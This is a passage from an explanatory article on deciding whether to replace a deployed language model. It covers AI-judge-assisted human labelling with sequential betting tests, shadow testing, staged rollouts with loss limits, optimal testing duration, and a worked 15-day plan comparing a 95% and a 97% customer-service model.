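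The test may need even more requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Correcting an error of that size would multiply the number of requests by roughly three to six. A company can understate its standard errors in this way by counting ten rewordings of one question as ten independent tests.

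### Using an AI judge to save human labels

Human grading is often the slowest part of an offline test. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use an AI judge to reduce the amount of human grading needed. Their method classifies an update as improved if accuracy rises by more than a tolerance δ, worsened if it falls by more than δ, and negligible otherwise.

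Each request has a score of 1 if only the new version answers it correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The judge predicts every score, and people then label one request at a time. Each label gives an estimate of the overall change,

Z = μ + (Y − m) / r

where μ is the judge's average prediction over all requests, Y is the score from the human label, m is the judge's prediction for that request, and r is how much likelier the method was to pick that request than a uniform random draw would be. The second term corrects the judge's errors, so a poor judge makes the test slower but not less reliable.

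The method decides when to stop by treating the labels as a series of bets. A test for improvement starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Z − δ) after each label, where λ is the size of the bet. If the true improvement is no more than δ, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40. A wrong decision requires one of two such tests to fail, so the total risk is at most 5%. The company can therefore check the result after every label and stop at any time, which would make an ordinary test unreliable.

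Zhou and colleagues also change which requests people label. In their method, the chance of labeling a request is at least proportional to how far its score could fall below the judge's prediction. The usual approach concentrates on requests where the judge's prediction is uncertain, but a judge that gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right can still be badly wrong. If people rarely label such requests, one wrong prediction would have an enormous weight, so the bets have to stay small and the wealth grows slowly.

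Labelling requests at random without a judge took 2.45 times as many labels in simulations, 2.39 times as many on a set of factual questions with human-marked answers, and 5.41 times as many on a multiple-choice test. Most of this saving comes from using a judge. Random labelling with a judge took only 1.16 times as many labels in the simulations and 1.36 times as many on the multiple-choice test. Zhou and colleagues recorded no wrong decisions in 28,800 runs on the real questions.

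The method reduces labeling less when the lead is close to the tolerance. With free-text replies and an improvement two points above the tolerance, it needed between 518 and 1,535 labels out of 3,000, depending on the judge's accuracy. It reduces labeling far more when the models give short answers, because two identical answers need no label. If the models in the example only sorted requests into categories, they would differ on at most 6% of them, and people would need to check only about 50 of the 850.

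### Shadow testing

In *shadow testing*, a company sends live requests to both the incumbent and the candidate but uses only the incumbent's answers. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that, unlike a fixed set of test prompts, this exposes the candidate to real workloads and prompt lengths. It recommends the same check when only the hardware or serving software changes. Shadow testing also covers the questions customers are asking now, including ones nobody thought to put in the test set.

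Shadow testing can't show how the candidate's answers would affect the people who receive them. For example, staff who know only the incumbent's weak spots might let more errors reach customers at first, and shadow testing would not reveal this.

Conversations have a similar problem because the customer's second message responds to the incumbent's first reply, so from then on the candidate is continuing a conversation it didn't start. An agent in shadow also must not carry out its actions, or a customer could get two refunds. So the company can log the refund the candidate would have made, but not what would have happened next.

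*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited rollouts, with stopping criteria set in advance, for features that directly influence what users do. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites an interview study whose title quotes a practitioner: "we have no idea how models will behave in production until production".

### Releasing a model in stages

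In a *staged rollout*, the candidate answers a small share of real customers, and the share grows if the results are good. Engineers call the first release a canary. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a changed prompt gets 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and is withdrawn if quality drops.

At 1,000 requests a day, that recipe gives the candidate between 50 and 200 requests, which can be enough to detect a worse model but is seldom enough to confirm a better one. If the candidate's true success rate were 90%, a test at the 5% level would detect the decline 38% of the time with 50 requests and 86% with 200. If its true rate were 97%, the test would detect the improvement only 28% of the time, even with 200 requests.

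Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, treat the rollout as a bandit problem with a limit on total loss. Their method works as follows:

1. Set the largest total loss the company will accept, and the accepted chance of exceeding it.
2. Divide that chance among the stages. With 5% and ten stages, each gets about 0.5%.
3. Assign customers to the two models at random and compare the results.
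4. For the next stage, find the largest number of customers the candidate can serve while the chance of exceeding the total limit stays within that stage's share. Never give it more than half.
5. If no number qualifies, give it none.

Offline evidence allows a much larger first live stage. Suppose the company accepts a 5% chance of more than 20 extra failures in total over three stages. If it expects the models to be equally good but could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, the method allows about 90 requests in the first stage. If offline tests have reduced that uncertainty to one point, the method allows about 580.

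In 5,000 simulated rollouts for each of several kinds of data, the method exceeded the limit about 1.2% of the time, when 5% was allowed. The method failed when the new version kept getting worse from stage to stage, because it predicts each stage from earlier ones. Holding back part of the budget helped when a release started badly and then improved. Li and colleagues also applied the method to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, where one variant produced a schedule roughly like the one LinkedIn's staff had chosen. For privacy reasons they had only group averages and simulated the individual results, so the LinkedIn test is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a real release.

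The company also needs someone with the authority to stop the trial. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends naming that person and the stopping condition in advance, and keeping the candidate unchanged throughout. A company that tests a model through a pointer such as chat-latest can't be sure the candidate stays unchanged, because the provider may replace the model during the trial. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, before full release, a company should test its procedure for going back to the old model. That procedure has to restore the old prompts and settings too.

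Muthusamy, Slominski and Ishakian (2019), in *Towards enterprise-ready AI deployments*, suggest using a new model only where it is confident or where the input resembles past inputs, and falling back to the old model otherwise. This protects customers, but it gives the new model the easier requests. A company that compared the new model's success rate on those requests with the old model's rate on all requests would overestimate the new model.

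### When to stop testing

More testing reduces the risk of choosing the wrong model but leaves less time to benefit from the right one. Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenger*, analyse this trade-off for a lender that gains access to new data about loan applicants. Its incumbent model can't use the data, so the lender trains a challenger on the few loans for which the data exist. The challenger starts out weak and improves as loans accumulate. At each review the lender can switch to the challenger, discard it for good, or continue collecting data.

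If the lender plans for T periods and switches after t of them, its gain before costs is proportional to

(T − t) × G(t)

where G(t) is the challenger's lead over the incumbent at that point. Waiting increases G(t) but reduces T − t. In the main version of the model, costs affect whether switching pays but not when to do it. The best time depends on how fast the challenger learns. Digalakis and colleagues prove that a procedure can come close to the best possible result without knowing this speed, provided that it stops after a number of periods of the order of T^(2/3) and then makes a reliable decision. A service that will run eight times as long therefore justifies about four times as much testing.

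A finished language model doesn't improve while a company tests it, but a similar calculation gives the same scale. Suppose each test request causes a fixed loss. After m requests, the error in the estimated lead is proportional to 1/√m, and a wrong choice caused by that error loses up to T/√m over the life of the service. Leaving out constants, the total loss is m + T/√m, which is lowest when m is proportional to T^(2/3). The constants matter in practice, so a company can't use this rule to set an exact date.

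Digalakis and colleagues tested three kinds of rule on 705,302 loans from the lending platform LendingClub. The incumbent used seven facts about each loan and applicant, and the challenger used 29. The first of eight possible decision points came after 500 loans and the last after 127,500. The best time to switch was around the fourth point in one scenario and the sixth in another.

- A one-shot rule evaluated the challenger once, on a fixed date. It did well when the date happened to be right and much worse when it was not.
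- A greedy rule switched or discarded as soon as the current results seemed clear enough. It sometimes discarded a good challenger at the first few reviews.
- A look-ahead rule estimated how fast the challenger was improving and continued while further improvement could still justify the wait. The version that also allowed for statistical error stayed close to the best possible result in both scenarios.

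The greedy rule drops good challengers because early estimates are noisy and because the challenger in this setting is still learning. A finished language model is no longer learning, so only the noise applies, but unlucky early results can still exclude a good candidate permanently.

The study probably makes the choice look clearer than it usually is. Digalakis and colleagues left out three variables, including the interest rate, partly to widen the gap between the two models. They also measured gains by a statistical score and assumed each point was worth a fixed amount of money.

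### Few switches without lock-in

Infrequent switching is weak evidence of lock-in, because a company that tests carefully may also reject most candidates. Dutta's rule for replacing cryptocurrency forecasting models rejected 414 of 528 candidates after one-week trials, yet its average prediction error was 0.15% lower than under scheduled replacement, which put every retrained model into service immediately.

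In the second half of the data, the one-week trial correctly predicted whether a candidate would do better or worse than the incumbent over the next three weeks in only 74% of cases. That was enough because the trial screened out the most harmful candidates. With a different type of model, candidates that had looked good on past data did very badly on new data. The rule refused 236 of 240, and the average loss stayed at 1.071, almost the same as with no replacement, while automatic replacement raised it above 12.

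These incumbents kept learning from new results while in service, which made them harder to beat than a language model with fixed weights. A company could check whether it is right to reject candidates by running some of the rejected ones in shadow for a few more weeks. If many of them turn out better than the incumbent, the company's rule for accepting a successor is too strict.

Trials can also do more harm than they prevent. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) used 13 streams of changing data to test a procedure that gave every retrained model a two-stage live trial. When retraining was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the trial improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. A trial keeps an outdated model in use longer, which matters more when the data change quickly and a bad replacement is easy to replace. The experiments counted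 every error as equally bad, so they don't support skipping trials where a single failure can do serious harm.

### A plan for the 95% and 97% models

Suppose the customer-service company handles 1,000 requests a day, can grade 50 pairs of replies a day, and learns within a day whether a request succeeded. It expects another version in about two months. The plan below combines a shadow test, a trial on a small share of live requests, and a fixed decision date.

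| Days | What the company does | When it rejects the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Runs the candidate in shadow and grades 400 pairs of replies, with the models' names hidden | The results can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that it is two or more points worse |
| 9–10 | Gives it 5% of customers, or 100 requests | Ten or more requests fail |
| 11–14 | Gives it 25% of customers, or 1,000 requests | Its live failures exceed the number expected from the incumbent by 20 |
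| 15 | Compares both models' live success rates since day 9 | Its rate is not higher than the incumbent's |

The offline stage only has to rule out a serious decline, so it needs 400 pairs instead of 850. On day 15 the company picks the model with the better live results, even if the difference falls short of 95% confidence. This rule treats rejecting a better model as just as bad as accepting a worse one. The next table shows roughly how often the company would adopt candidates of different quality, if graders and customers agree about what counts as success.

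| Candidate's true success rate | Chance that the company adopts it |
|---|---|
| 97% | 99% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 95% | 31% |
| 94% | 2% |
| 90% | below 0.1% |

The live limits matter most when graders miss a flaw in the candidate. Suppose its replies look fine to graders but solve only 90% of customers' problems. The company would reject it after the first 100 live requests slightly more than half the time. Otherwise, the candidate would usually reach the limit of 20 extra failures after about 450 requests.

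When the candidate is good, most of the harm from testing comes from delay. Switching to the 97% model on the first day would have prevented about 260 more failures over the two weeks than the plan does. The eight days of grading account for 160 of these, so a second grader, who would halve that time, would prevent about 80 failures. A fixed date also limits delay. The better model would prevent about 920 failures in the roughly 46 days between day 14 and the next version, and each further day of testing would reduce that number by 20.

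The plan provides little evidence about rare serious failures. Even if all 1,500 graded and live requests pass without one, the rule of three shows only that the rate is below 0.2%. The company should therefore keep fixed limits on what either model can do, such as a maximum refund. It should also check refunds and other important categories against an anchor.

A company with 50 requests a day would need about four months to complete the same live stages, and by then two newer versions would probably be out. It can instead rely more on stored requests, grading 850 pairs in 17 days, and then send half of its customers to the candidate for two weeks. Those 350 live requests would very probably reveal a doubled failure rate but would not confirm a two-point lead, so the company would have to base that part of the decision on the offline results.
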